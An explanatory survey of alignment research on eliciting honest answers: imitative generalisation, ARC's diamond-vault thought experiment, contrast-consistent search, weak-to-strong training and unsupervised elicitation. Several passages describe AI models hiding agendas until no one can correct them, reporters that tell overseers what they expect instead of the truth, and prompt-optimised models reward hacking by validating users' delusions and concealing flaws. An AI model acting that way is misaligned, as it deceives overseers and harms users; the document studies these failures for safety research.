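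He also argued that a poor prior favours hypotheses that contain a better prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner prefers short programs, and the shortest direct description of the world takes 1,000 bits in its programming language. Another program uses 300 bits to describe an agent that reasons carefully about which worlds are likely, and the agent needs only 500 more bits to identify the right one. The indirect program is 200 bits shorter, so it starts with 2²⁰⁰ times as much weight. The agent's advantage comes from reasoning that the learner's prior leaves out. For example, it can ignore every world in which nothing like itself could exist. The agent might have goals of its own, predict well only because that serves them, and stop predicting well once it expects that nobody can correct it any more.

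Christiano proposes giving the learner a prior so good that no hypothesis would gain an advantage by using its own prior instead. He was unsure how serious either danger would be in practice. The experiments with image classifiers and insecure code support his more modest claim that networks generalise in ways people don't endorse, but they are not evidence that training produces hidden agents.

### From a large dataset to a short text

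Let D be a set of forecasting questions from the past few years with their outcomes, and D′ a set of questions about the coming years. If D is small, a person can study it and use what they learn to answer the questions in D′. If D′ is too large for that, the person can answer a random sample of it, and a network can learn to imitate those answers and answer the rest. The person then generalises from past to future, and the network only has to generalise from some questions in D′ to others from the same source, which networks do fairly well.

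This fails when D contains billions of examples, because nobody can study them all. Christiano's solution is to replace D with a text, z, that a person can read. It might contain a few forecasting models, some background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, worked on the idea with him and explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). It has four steps:

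1. People judge how plausible different texts are before seeing the data. They compare two texts at a time, because asking for a probability directly would be unreasonable. A model learns to predict their judgements.
2. People assume that a text is true and judge how likely each label y in D is for its input x. A second model learns to predict these judgements.
3. A search looks for the text with the best combined score. As it reaches new texts, people judge those as well, and both models train again.
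4. People use the winning text, z\*, to label a random sample of D′. A third model learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

The combined score is

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where both probabilities come from people, or from the models that imitate them, and the sum runs over all the examples in D.

This is Bayes' rule in logarithms. The rule gives the probability of a text after seeing the data as

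P(z | D) = P(z) × P(D | z) / P(D)

The first term of the score is the logarithm of the prior, P(z). The sum is the logarithm of the likelihood, P(D | z), provided that someone who accepts z would learn nothing more about one example from another. P(D) is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The highest-scoring text is therefore the one a person would find most probable if they could update on all of D, although nobody has to consider more than one example at a time.

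The second model learns what people would say rather than the correct labels, so memorising facts about D doesn't help it. A fact about D can improve the score only if it appears in z, where people can read it. If we instead asked an AI for predictions with explanations and penalised explanations that sound suspicious, the AI could give explanations that don't match how it makes its predictions. Under this proposal, z scores well only if people can use it to predict.

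Christiano wanted z to express uncertainty too, for instance by saying that each infected person infects between two and three others, with every value in that range equally likely. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that the formula as written selects the single most probable text. If z gives one rule and omits another that is almost as probable, people using it won't know to be unsure.

### Huskies on snow

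In Barnes's example, the workers who label photographs know what a dog breed is but can't identify all the breeds. Every husky in D stands on snow, while some in D′ stand on grass. One candidate text says that a photograph with a mostly white lower half shows a husky, and another says that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Both texts fit D if no other breed in D stands on snow.

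Suppose D has 100 photographs of huskies, and people given either text assign the label "husky" a probability of 0.95 for each photograph. All the numbers in this table are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| | White lower half | Large, fluffy, wolf-like dog |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the human prior | −25 | −10 |
| Log-likelihood of the 100 labels | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Score | −30.1 | −15.1 |

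The second text wins by 15, or odds of about 3.3 million to one, entirely because of the prior. People know that a breed name refers to the dog, not the ground beneath it. They will probably use this text to label a photograph of a husky on grass correctly, and the final model learns to do the same.

But the white rule may be easier to apply. If people using it gave each label a probability of 0.99, its score on 100 photographs would rise only to −26.0, still below the score for the wolf-like dog. With 1,000 photographs it would score −35.1, against −61.3 for the wolf-like dog. The white rule moves ahead at 364 photographs, because the prior counts once while every photograph adds to the advantage of the better fit. A human prior can therefore break ties and outweigh small differences in fit, but with enough data it can't make up for a consistently worse fit. This matters because unwanted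 hypotheses sometimes fit better, as general malice did in the experiments with bad medical advice.

A better text could close the gap. More detail about ears and tails might raise 0.95 to 0.99, though it would somewhat lower the text's prior plausibility. The text could also include the fact that whoever took these photographs found their huskies in snow. People could then use the snow as a clue in D and ignore it in D′, because they understand that a photographer's habits aren't a feature of the breed.

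Barnes admits that nobody would use the method for this task, since a developer could just give the workers a guide to dog breeds. She intends it for subjects that have no guide and are too complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

### Can people supply the prior?

A critic of the proposal objected that people are very bad at assigning priors, even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. Barnes replied that scientists mostly collect data and measure likelihoods, and still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit the data. She also argued that the best prior people can reach with AI assistance is the best one available, because if they thought a neural network's prior was better, they could adopt it.

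Her reply implies that the human prior is the best one available, but not that it is good enough. In the husky example, people could overrate the white rule by a factor of 1,000 and underrate the right text by the same factor, and the right text would still be chosen. For an unseen technology, nobody knows how wide the gap between the two texts would be or whether it would favour the right one.

People also have to understand the text, and Barnes doubts that words can efficiently convey everything a network learns. Even recognising dogs is harder to learn from a description than from a few pictures, and it is much less clear how to help a person follow instructions about how proteins fold. Searching for the best text is difficult too, because gradient descent can't adjust words in small steps as it adjusts weights. Barnes suggests that people could propose hypotheses and a model could learn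 to imitate the way they explore. Christiano was fairly optimistic about such engineering problems, but he accepted that finding z\* has to be nearly as easy as training a network directly on D, because otherwise developers who skip the human prior will have better systems.

### Judging a text as long as a library

To match a large network, z might have to contain as much text as a library. Christiano proposed that people then get help from AI systems, either by having assistants work on parts of a question (amplification) or by judging a debate between two AIs. This seems workable when someone uses z to label one photograph, because they need only the entries on similar-looking dogs. The prior is harder to judge because it concerns all of z at once.

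Suppose P(z) is the probability that every statement in the text z is true. A single statement that is certainly false makes P(z) zero, and 1,000 independent statements that are each 99 per cent likely to be true make it about 1 in 23,000. In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, suggests replacing the text with a network that generates statements and assigns them probabilities, but he describes a difficulty that this doesn't remove.

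If four statements say in slightly different words that a husky is a big, fluffy, wolf-like dog, and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9, because they are true or false together. Adding an unrelated statement with the same probability, such as "tomatoes are usually red", lowers the joint probability to about 0.8. Treating the four husky statements as independent would give 0.66 before the tomato statement was added. With 1,000 such paraphrases, the same mistake would make the logarithm of the joint probability −105 instead of about −0.1. That error is seven times the difference that decided between the two husky texts.

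Sorting the statements into separate topics can't solve this. A network that generates sentences can usually move from one to another through small changes, so a long chain of statements, each closely related to the next, could lead from huskies to tomatoes. No point on the chain clearly separates the related statements from the unrelated ones.

People manage by considering a few statements at a time, and Irving hoped that some version of this would be enough. Under what he called the n-way assumption, the probability of the whole text can be calculated from the joint probabilities of n statements at a time. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this is false if taken literally. Consider the claims that the result is 1 or 2, that it is 1 or 3, and that it is 2 or 3. Any two are both true a quarter of the time, but all three are never true together. If the third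 claim is instead that the result is 1 or 4, any two are still both true a quarter of the time, but now all three are true together a quarter of the time as well. A judge who sees the claims only in pairs can't tell these two sets apart, so a dishonest debater could make an impossible set look probable.

Rohin Shah suggested to Irving that ordinary debate might deal with the problem. For example, one AI claims that P(z) is 10⁻³⁰, with 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other AI says that P(z) is 10⁻²⁴, because the second half should be 10⁻¹¹. They keep dividing the part they disagree about until they reach a single sentence, which a person judges. Irving replied that this seemed to rely on the n-way assumption with n = 2, because the person judges only one or two statements. Shah answered that the person would need to know how probable the last sentence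 is given all the others. Nobody can judge that immediately, so the AIs would have to keep debating it, quoting from the rest of the text. He added that debates about ordinary questions also refer to a lot of material, so they should face the same obstacle. Irving disagreed, because people may be able to check debates on some questions but not others. Neither of them knew what a transcript of such a debate would look like, which Irving took as evidence that a suitable protocol may not exist, or at least that finding one may take work.

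They also discussed whether an approximation would be safe. Shah expected that as AI systems become more intelligent, they will eventually find arguments that exploit any error in the approximation. Irving thought this doesn't always follow. Computers round off their arithmetic, but for some calculations there is a proof that the error stays within a fixed bound, so no system, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds it. The n-way assumption would need a similar bound, and researchers would have to understand how the assumption fails before they could set one.

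If people could estimate P(z) reliably, they could catch errors that a single debate misses. Suppose an AI describes 1,000 outcomes, only one of which can happen, and gives each a probability of 1 per cent. Anyone who looks at ten of them sees nothing wrong, but the total is 1,000 per cent. Irving also borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggests that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to price, and a higher minimum wage only if it responds weakly. An AI could recommend both policies in separate conversations without contradicting itself in either. If it had to base both answers on the same text, the text would have to specify whether supply responds strongly or weakly. Evan Hubinger, who published the discussion, suggested letting a debater point out how the other AI would have answered a different question. But he saw no remedy for an inconsistency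 spread over too many answers for anyone to show it to a person.

### When a network has to hold the text

Christiano's first idea for a very long z was to train another model to supply it piece by piece, for instance by giving the 500th word when asked for word 500. This seems to bring the original problem back, because the new model has a neural network's prior, as do the models that predict people's judgements. Christiano answered that a strange prior causes problems when a network moves to a different kind of input, and that each model here should work only on the kind it trained on. An assistant that helps people with D′ must therefore also train on D′. He also considered a z with a hidden part that matters only for D′. He argued that the model that judges plausibility should examine that part during training, because it is meant to point out needless complexity.

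About a year later, Christiano had largely abandoned the idea of a separate model that supplies an enormous text. He now expected z\* to be about as large as the ordinary network it competes with and to reflect that network's structure. Irving likewise thought z would probably end up being the network's weights.

Barnes describes a version in which z is a network with written notes on its parts. One note might say that neuron 327 detects dogs' ears, and another that the final neuron detects huskies. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together, and people judge whether the notes make sense. People would then not need to explain in words how to see, including how to find an edge from individual pixels. A blind person could label photographs by reading which of the detectors for ears, tails and fluffy coats had responded.

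But a note can be wrong, and the network would do just as well on D if someone labelled the snow detector "husky detector". Barnes hopes that the prior would count against this label, because people would find it implausible that white ground alone could set off a husky detector. They would first have to see that the part responds to white ground, so the method would depend on understanding what happens inside a network. It would then be close to Chris Olah's idea of Microscope AI, in which people study what a trained network has learned and never run it directly. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the two proposals may become the same if z has to be the weights.

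Even a perfect z would leave the danger of a hidden agent. Shah noted that a system with an incentive to generalise as people do may still have a different goal and give human-like answers only to achieve it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* makes the same point and adds that a model might be able to tell how much time has passed or when people can no longer modify it. D′ would then look different to the model in training and in use.

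Random sampling can miss rare failures too. Suppose people check 10,000 inputs from D′ and the final model then handles 100,000 more. If each answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being disastrous, there is about a 10 per cent chance of at least one disastrous answer during the check and a 63 per cent chance of at least one afterwards. Christiano accepted that sampling guarantees only average quality, and that developers would need another method, such as searching for inputs on which the model fails. He saw the proposal as making that search possible, because without z people wouldn't know which answers on D′ were failures.

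### A test with written strategies

In 2021 Barnes told AXRP host Daniel Filan that nobody had a version of the method that seemed likely to work, though one could describe completely impractical versions that would more or less do the right thing. The experiment in Caleb Biddulph and Micah Carroll's *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026) comes closer to a practical version. In it, a language model learned through changes to its written instructions while its weights stayed fixed.

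Biddulph and Carroll used a method called GEPA. One model, the executor, follows a set of instructions to attempt many tasks and receives a reward for each attempt. A second model, the optimiser, reads the attempts and their rewards and proposes better instructions. The process repeats, keeping the instructions that earn the highest rewards. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately used rewards that a model could exploit. One set of multiple-choice questions included hints towards wrong answers in half the cases, and following them raised the reward. In another task, simulated users described delusions, and agreeing with those who had trusted AI advice in the past raised the reward. In a third task, the model built chains of words, such as "rock, roll, dice", and criticised its own work, so it could impress the grader by hiding flaws.

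Instructions that led to frequent cheating described it openly in a significant majority of cases. Models that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning and cheated about as often mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. For the task with delusions, one set of instructions told the executor to look through the user's history, debunk the ideas of people who consult professionals, and validate those of people who follow advice blindly. The researchers then had a language model delete any descriptions of cheating from the instructions. The reward and the rate of cheating generally fell, while performance on what the researchers wanted improved.

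A commenter on the post saw big similarities to imitative generalisation and knew of no empirical work on it. The instructions correspond to z, and the executor corresponds to the people who read it. The experiment shows that a search can find useful strategies expressed in words, although in two of the three tasks no instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. But plausibility didn't influence the search. The researchers removed instructions afterwards, and did so for being exploitative rather than for being unlikely to be true. They also stayed within the same three kinds of task, so the experiment doesn't test the main claim of imitative generalisation, that a human prior improves answers on unfamiliar inputs.

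Two of the failures matter for any method that relies on people reading z. In an early version of the word task, the executor often left out criticism of its own work even before training. The optimised instructions therefore didn't need to mention this, so people reading them wouldn't have learned of it. In other cases, harmless-looking phrases survived the deletions and still caused cheating. An instruction to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the executor endorse users' delusions, and telling it that it was a "logic engine" built to work with a grading script made it copy answers from a fake script more often. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could spot such phrases, but that person would have to predict how a sentence affects a language model, which is harder than judging whether the sentence is plausible.

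## Penalties meant to favour honest answers over predicted human answers

Christiano wanted a human prior partly because a system trained on checkable questions might learn to give the answers people would give instead of the true ones. By 2021 he was also looking for ways to penalise that policy directly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a story about a diamond to explain the problem.

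### The diamond and the camera

An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out the actions whose video scores best. Most action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or make the camera keep showing a diamond that is gone, and its predicted video would look perfect.

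To predict that video, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. ARC therefore wants to add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers train the reporter on simple situations where people are sure what happened.

At least two reporters would do perfectly in that training. The direct translator finds the parts of the predictor that represent the diamond and puts them into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video and gives that as its answer. If a convincing fake replaces the diamond, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If people mislabel any training examples, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator, because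 it predicts their mistakes.

ARC restricts the problem to plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, on which anyone who knew what had happened would agree. A solution would give people the information they need to reach an informed verdict, but it wouldn't determine what a system should do where people have no settled verdict.

Developers could try to distinguish the two reporters with harder examples, in which someone operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws and the operator exploits number 9. This fools an observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90, so a reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong. Simulating a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, would give the right answer here, but would still fail if the AI later exploited physics that no person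 understands. Giving the operator AI assistance, or a better model of the world found through imitative generalisation, would let them label harder examples. ARC argued that this might still not be enough, because the best model of the world might contain nothing that people recognise as a diamond.

### Penalties and their counterexamples

ARC then looked for a regulariser that would select the direct translator even when both reporters fit every example. Its method is a game in which a "builder" proposes a way of training and a "breaker" describes a possible world, however unlikely, in which it fails. In most of these arguments, the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities.

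A penalty on complexity should favour the direct translator because it only has to locate a few human concepts in the predictor, whereas the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. This can fail when the predictor is very large. Suppose the human simulator takes 10 million bits to describe. If the predictor represents solid objects, the direct translator might take 1 million bits. If the predictor represents the world as molecules, atoms or fields, the direct translator needs a longer description, and once that exceeds 10 million bits, the penalty favours the human simulator.

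Penalising computation time has a similar rationale. The human simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But with 10¹³ variables, looking things up may be slow. The penalty still favours the direct translator if the training questions require so much reasoning that simulating a person takes even longer. The breaker replies that the questions may not require that much. Some do, such as what an encrypted message says, but both reporters could be equally unable to answer them. ARC considered this counterexample weaker than the others and thought a cleverly chosen dataset might overcome it.

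The reporters also use different variables. The predictor computes the video last, after it has computed what happens to the diamond. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and the screen tears a week later. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has represented the theft, but the human simulator cannot answer until the predictor has represented the tear, because that is what a person would notice. ARC therefore considered penalising a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the variables it reads. The penalty would also cover the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the predictor's computation itself.

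This fails with a more careful thief, who first tampers with the camera and then takes the diamond only if nobody will ever find out. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether it is. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favours it.

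Developers could also penalise a reporter for working with many predictors. The direct translator works with only one. It may depend, for instance, on whether variable 38 equals variable 187, so rearranging the predictor would turn its answers into nonsense. The human simulator needs only the video, so it gives plausible answers with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and outputting nonsense with all others. This adds little complexity if the description is short, as it might be for a predictor that tracks vast numbers of atoms using a few physical laws.

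The last penalty in the report is for inconsistency. If tampering occurs in two nearly identical situations but is obvious in only one, a human simulator reports it only in that one, and a person who compares the answers may become suspicious. But a reporter could learn to give answers that pass every comparison a person can make. With a large enough predictor, this may take less work than translating, because the work depends mainly on how people check the answers. ARC called this argument far from watertight.

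The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for other ideas, and its *ELK prize results* include a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. People's conclusions from a video ignore much of what the predictor represents, so predictions of those conclusions should vary less than honest answers. A human simulator could still earn the reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

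In several of these counterexamples, the penalty for simulating a person stays roughly the same while the penalty for translation grows with the predictor. The method could therefore select the honest reporter in a small system and the dishonest one in a larger system, and changing λ would not help, because both reporters fit the data. A successful test on today's models would not show that the penalty works on their successors. However, ARC's standard is very strict, and a penalty that fails in some imaginable world may work in ours. Christiano put the chance that the worst case can be solved at perhaps 50 per cent.

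### Contrast-consistent search

ARC tested its penalties only on paper. In 2022 Collin Burns and others proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which applies a simple consistency penalty to a real language model and needs no labelled answers. As Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, describe it, the researcher writes each question twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's internal activity for both. Subtracting the average activity for each ending removes most of the trace of the words "yes" and "no". A probe, which is a small classifier, then gives each version a probability of being true. For each question its loss is

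(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the probability for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. The squared bracket is zero when the two add up to one. The other term penalises a probe that avoids contradiction by giving everything a probability of a half. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2 the loss is 0.05, and if both are 0.5 it is 0.25.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any division of the questions into two groups has this structure, although the hope was that few things inside a model except its knowledge would. For example, a probe could accept "yes" for questions with an even number of letters and "no" for all the others. It would never contradict itself and would always be certain, so its loss would be zero. As with the polynomial's k, the loss doesn't determine which division the probe learns, and something else about the training does.

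They then checked which feature CCS finds in practice. In one experiment, the language model Chinchilla read film reviews, and the probes had to determine whether each review was positive. Unsupervised methods did well on the ordinary reviews. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random initialisation, instead perfectly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic version, the prompt said that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied and gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random, and the probes learned that opinion. On another dataset, where the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts about companies.

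The researchers planted these distractions, so the experiments don't show how often CCS would go wrong without them. In a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice was more insistent. But a probe that reports Alice's opinion is a simple human simulator, and the consistency penalty didn't prevent it. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most, had done 97 to 98 per cent as well as CCS in the original experiments, so the penalty may have contributed little even when CCS worked.

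### Strong models with weak supervisors

A year after CCS, Burns was a lead author of an OpenAI study of the same problem. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models to stand in for people and large ones to stand in for systems that people can't supervise reliably. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure was the share of the performance gap recovered:

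(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 90, a student that scores 75 has recovered half the gap between them, while a student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of it. In reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about 10 per cent.

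To discourage imitation, the researchers added a confidence loss, a term that rewards the student for being sure of its own answers. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes the total as

(1 − γ) × loss against the supervisor's label + γ × loss against the student's own answer

where γ rises from zero during training. Suppose the supervisor gives "true" a probability of 0.2 and the student leans towards "true". With the usual logarithmic loss, the total for that question is smallest when the student's probability is 0.2(1 − γ) + γ. That is 0.6 when γ is 0.5, so the student keeps its answer, but 0.36 when γ is 0.2, so it gives way.

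With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share recovered on the language datasets from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. It made results slightly worse for smaller students. It had little effect or did some harm when student and supervisor were close in size, and on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. The best results came from a chain of intermediate supervisors for chess, and from extra training on unlabelled chatbot replies for reward modelling. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight benefit in GPT-2 models, though it gave the confidence loss a weight of just 0.2.

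The confidence loss seems to reduce imitation. Without it, students with much weaker supervisors began to copy the supervisors' mistakes during training. Using the correct labels to choose when to stop training recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than using the supervisor's labels. With the confidence loss, the difference was about 5 points.

Imitation was also easier to avoid in this experiment than it would be with people. Burns and colleagues point out that the large models were not specifically trained to predict small ones, whereas a future system trained on human text will be very good at predicting people. Such a system would have a human simulator available from the start. The confidence loss strengthens whatever answer the student already leans towards, so it would make imitation worse if the student leaned towards the answer a person would give.

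### Doing without a supervisor

Unsupervised elicitation goes further and ignores people's labels altogether. In Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a model that has had no training beyond reading text chooses labels for a whole dataset, and then trains on them. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for the labels with the highest score:

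α × Σ log P(each label | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The probabilities come from the model itself, and α balances the two parts. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each one from the rest, which should happen when they all reflect a single concept. Labels would also be easy to predict if they were all the same, so the score subtracts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search begins with about eight random labels and adds or revises one at a time, occasionally accepting a worse score to avoid getting stuck.

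The researchers compared the resulting accuracy with that of models trained on external labels. The helpfulness row used labels from crowdworkers, and every other row used correct labels.

| Task | Outside labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
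| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

Wen and colleagues were suspicious of such good results, so they repeated the work on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of them replicated it separately on another model. The blog posts are the most relevant test here, because five human annotators scored only 60 per cent on them. The model scored almost 80 per cent, which it could not have done if it had learned to predict the annotators' guesses.

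ICM finds concepts that are already prominent in the model, and honesty may not be the most prominent. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, as expected for such an arbitrary preference. But "what most people would say" is a single coherent concept that a model trained on human writing probably represents well, and ICM's score does not penalise it.

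The same group used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they measure how well the assistant met the company's existing standards rather than how well it tells people things they can't check.

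### Harder tests, with known answers

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets make these methods look better than they are. They built harder datasets and tested CCS, other unsupervised methods and easy-to-hard generalisation on Llama 3.1 models. Easy-to-hard generalisation is the training ARC began with, which teaches the system on questions people can answer in the hope that it stays honest on the rest. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements that one number is larger than another, then applied it to harder subjects.

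One dataset paired a correct solution to a maths problem with a wrong one, and a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. On a collection of political claims, the researchers asked whether each claim was true. Every method except one type of ensemble gave answers that matched the claims' political leaning better than their truth.

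Another dataset contained sequences of computer commands, a few of them malicious. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99 per cent of the training sequences were safe, as one would expect in practice, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model, which is encouraging for honesty training on easy questions, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

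Canavan and colleagues also mixed the maths problems with statements about what governments ought to do. A good method would give the political statements middling scores, because they have no agreed answer. None of the methods did this reliably, and all scored the political statements with nearly as much confidence as the arithmetic. Combining methods helped in some cases but solved none of the problems. The study didn't test fine-tuning, so its results are weaker evidence about ICM in its full form and about the confidence loss.

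Several of these experiments used the correct answers for more than the final score. A CCS probe divides statements into two groups without showing which group is true, so the researchers used labels to decide. Canavan and colleagues read the models' activity from the layer where CCS worked best on the ordinary maths problems. Burns and colleagues checked their student models against correct labels many times while developing their methods, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets. Anyone applying these methods to a question that nobody can answer would have to make such choices without correct answers.

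When the experimenters already know the answers, a high score also can't rule out a system that predicts what a well-informed person would say, because that system would get them right too. A high score on the blog posts rules out a system that imitates the five annotators, but not one that imitates the bloggers, who knew their own gender. ARC describes the same problem with a thorough observer, who checks all 100 flaws in the camera but is still fooled by unfamiliar physics. Forecasts would be a fairer test, since nobody knows the answer when the system gives it, but they cover only outcomes that people can eventually observe.

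Failures are easier to interpret. If a method follows Alice even when the truth is available for comparison, there is no reason to trust it without that comparison. Canavan and colleagues consider using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could try the method on real examples beforehand, so a flaw might stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe.

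## Human similarity judgements, explanations and shape rules as constraints

A consistency penalty can work without human judgements about particular cases, but other regularisers depend on them. People who can't judge an answer may still know which of three things is the odd one out, which parts of a photograph are irrelevant to its label, or whether a credit score should rise or fall with income. These judgements are smaller than rating the plausibility of a whole written hypothesis, and a designer can turn each into a term in the training loss.

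### Matching what people find alike

Sotala proposed in 2015 that developers use human neural activity to shape an AI's concepts. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues tried something similar with mice. They recorded thousands of neurons in the animals' visual cortex while showing them photographs, then penalised an image classifier when it represented two pictures as more or less alike than the mice did. The classifier did about as well as before on ordinary pictures and better on noisy ones. This result is encouraging for the technique, but a mouse's visual cortex is unlikely to contain much about what people would reject.

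Other researchers started from human guesses about how a curve continues. A Gaussian process predicts a curve from a few of its points using a kernel, a formula for how alike two inputs are. The more alike the inputs, the closer the predicted outputs. With the three points from the polynomial example, if the kernel gives high similarity only to nearby inputs, the prediction at x = 10 falls back to a default, usually zero. If the kernel is the product of the two inputs, the prediction is 10.

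In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson and colleagues (2015) inferred the kernel that would produce people's extrapolations. *A glass-box interactive machine learning approach for solving NP-hard problems* (2017) describes the experiment, in which 40 people extrapolated a sequence of curves generated with known kernels and could learn about the kernel as they went. Wilson and colleagues also found that a standard automatic method for choosing between kernels tends to underfit. A kernel learned from people's extrapolations is a prior taken directly from human judgement, but the method works only for curves that people can look at and continue.

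Photographs allow a much larger test. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, began with THINGS, a public dataset of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people who looked at three photographs at a time and chose the odd one out. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

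All 4.7 million answers concern only 1,854 photographs, one for each kind of object. Large networks trained directly on so few pictures overfit and lose much of what they could do before, so the researchers first built a "teacher". They took SigLIP, a model trained on captioned images, left its weights alone and learned only a linear map from its representation x of a picture to a new one:

x′ = Wx + b

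The loss rewarded the teacher for matching people's choices, including an estimate of how divided people would be on each triplet. It also contained the penalty

λ‖W − cI‖²

where c is the average of the numbers on W's diagonal and I is the identity matrix. If W equals cI, the map stretches everything by the same amount and every picture keeps its nearest neighbours. The penalty therefore protects fine distinctions that SigLIP already made, such as those between breeds of dog. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7 per cent of test triplets, compared with 44.2 per cent for the original SigLIP. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent, and disagreement among people sets a ceiling of about 66.7 per cent.

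The researchers then used the teacher instead of people to judge new triplets. They sorted about 1.3 million photographs into 500 clusters and formed ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. They used the teacher's judgements to fine-tune other vision models, the "students". For each triplet, a student's similarities give a probability that each pair is the closest, and its loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and its own. Suppose the teacher gives the fox and the cat 0.8 and the other two pairs 0.1 each. A student that gives 0.8 to the fox and the starfish and 0.1 to each of the other pairs has a loss of 1.46. If it rates the three pairs equally, the loss is 0.46. The loss is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. A further penalty keeps the student's weights near their original values.

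To test the students, the researchers collected new judgements from 473 people. When the three pictures came from quite different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people on 36 to 57 per cent of triplets, and the fine-tuned models on 66 to 69 per cent. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others 62 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. On these triplets, its correlation with the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. This could help with abstention, since a model's uncertainty would be a better guide to when to ask a person.

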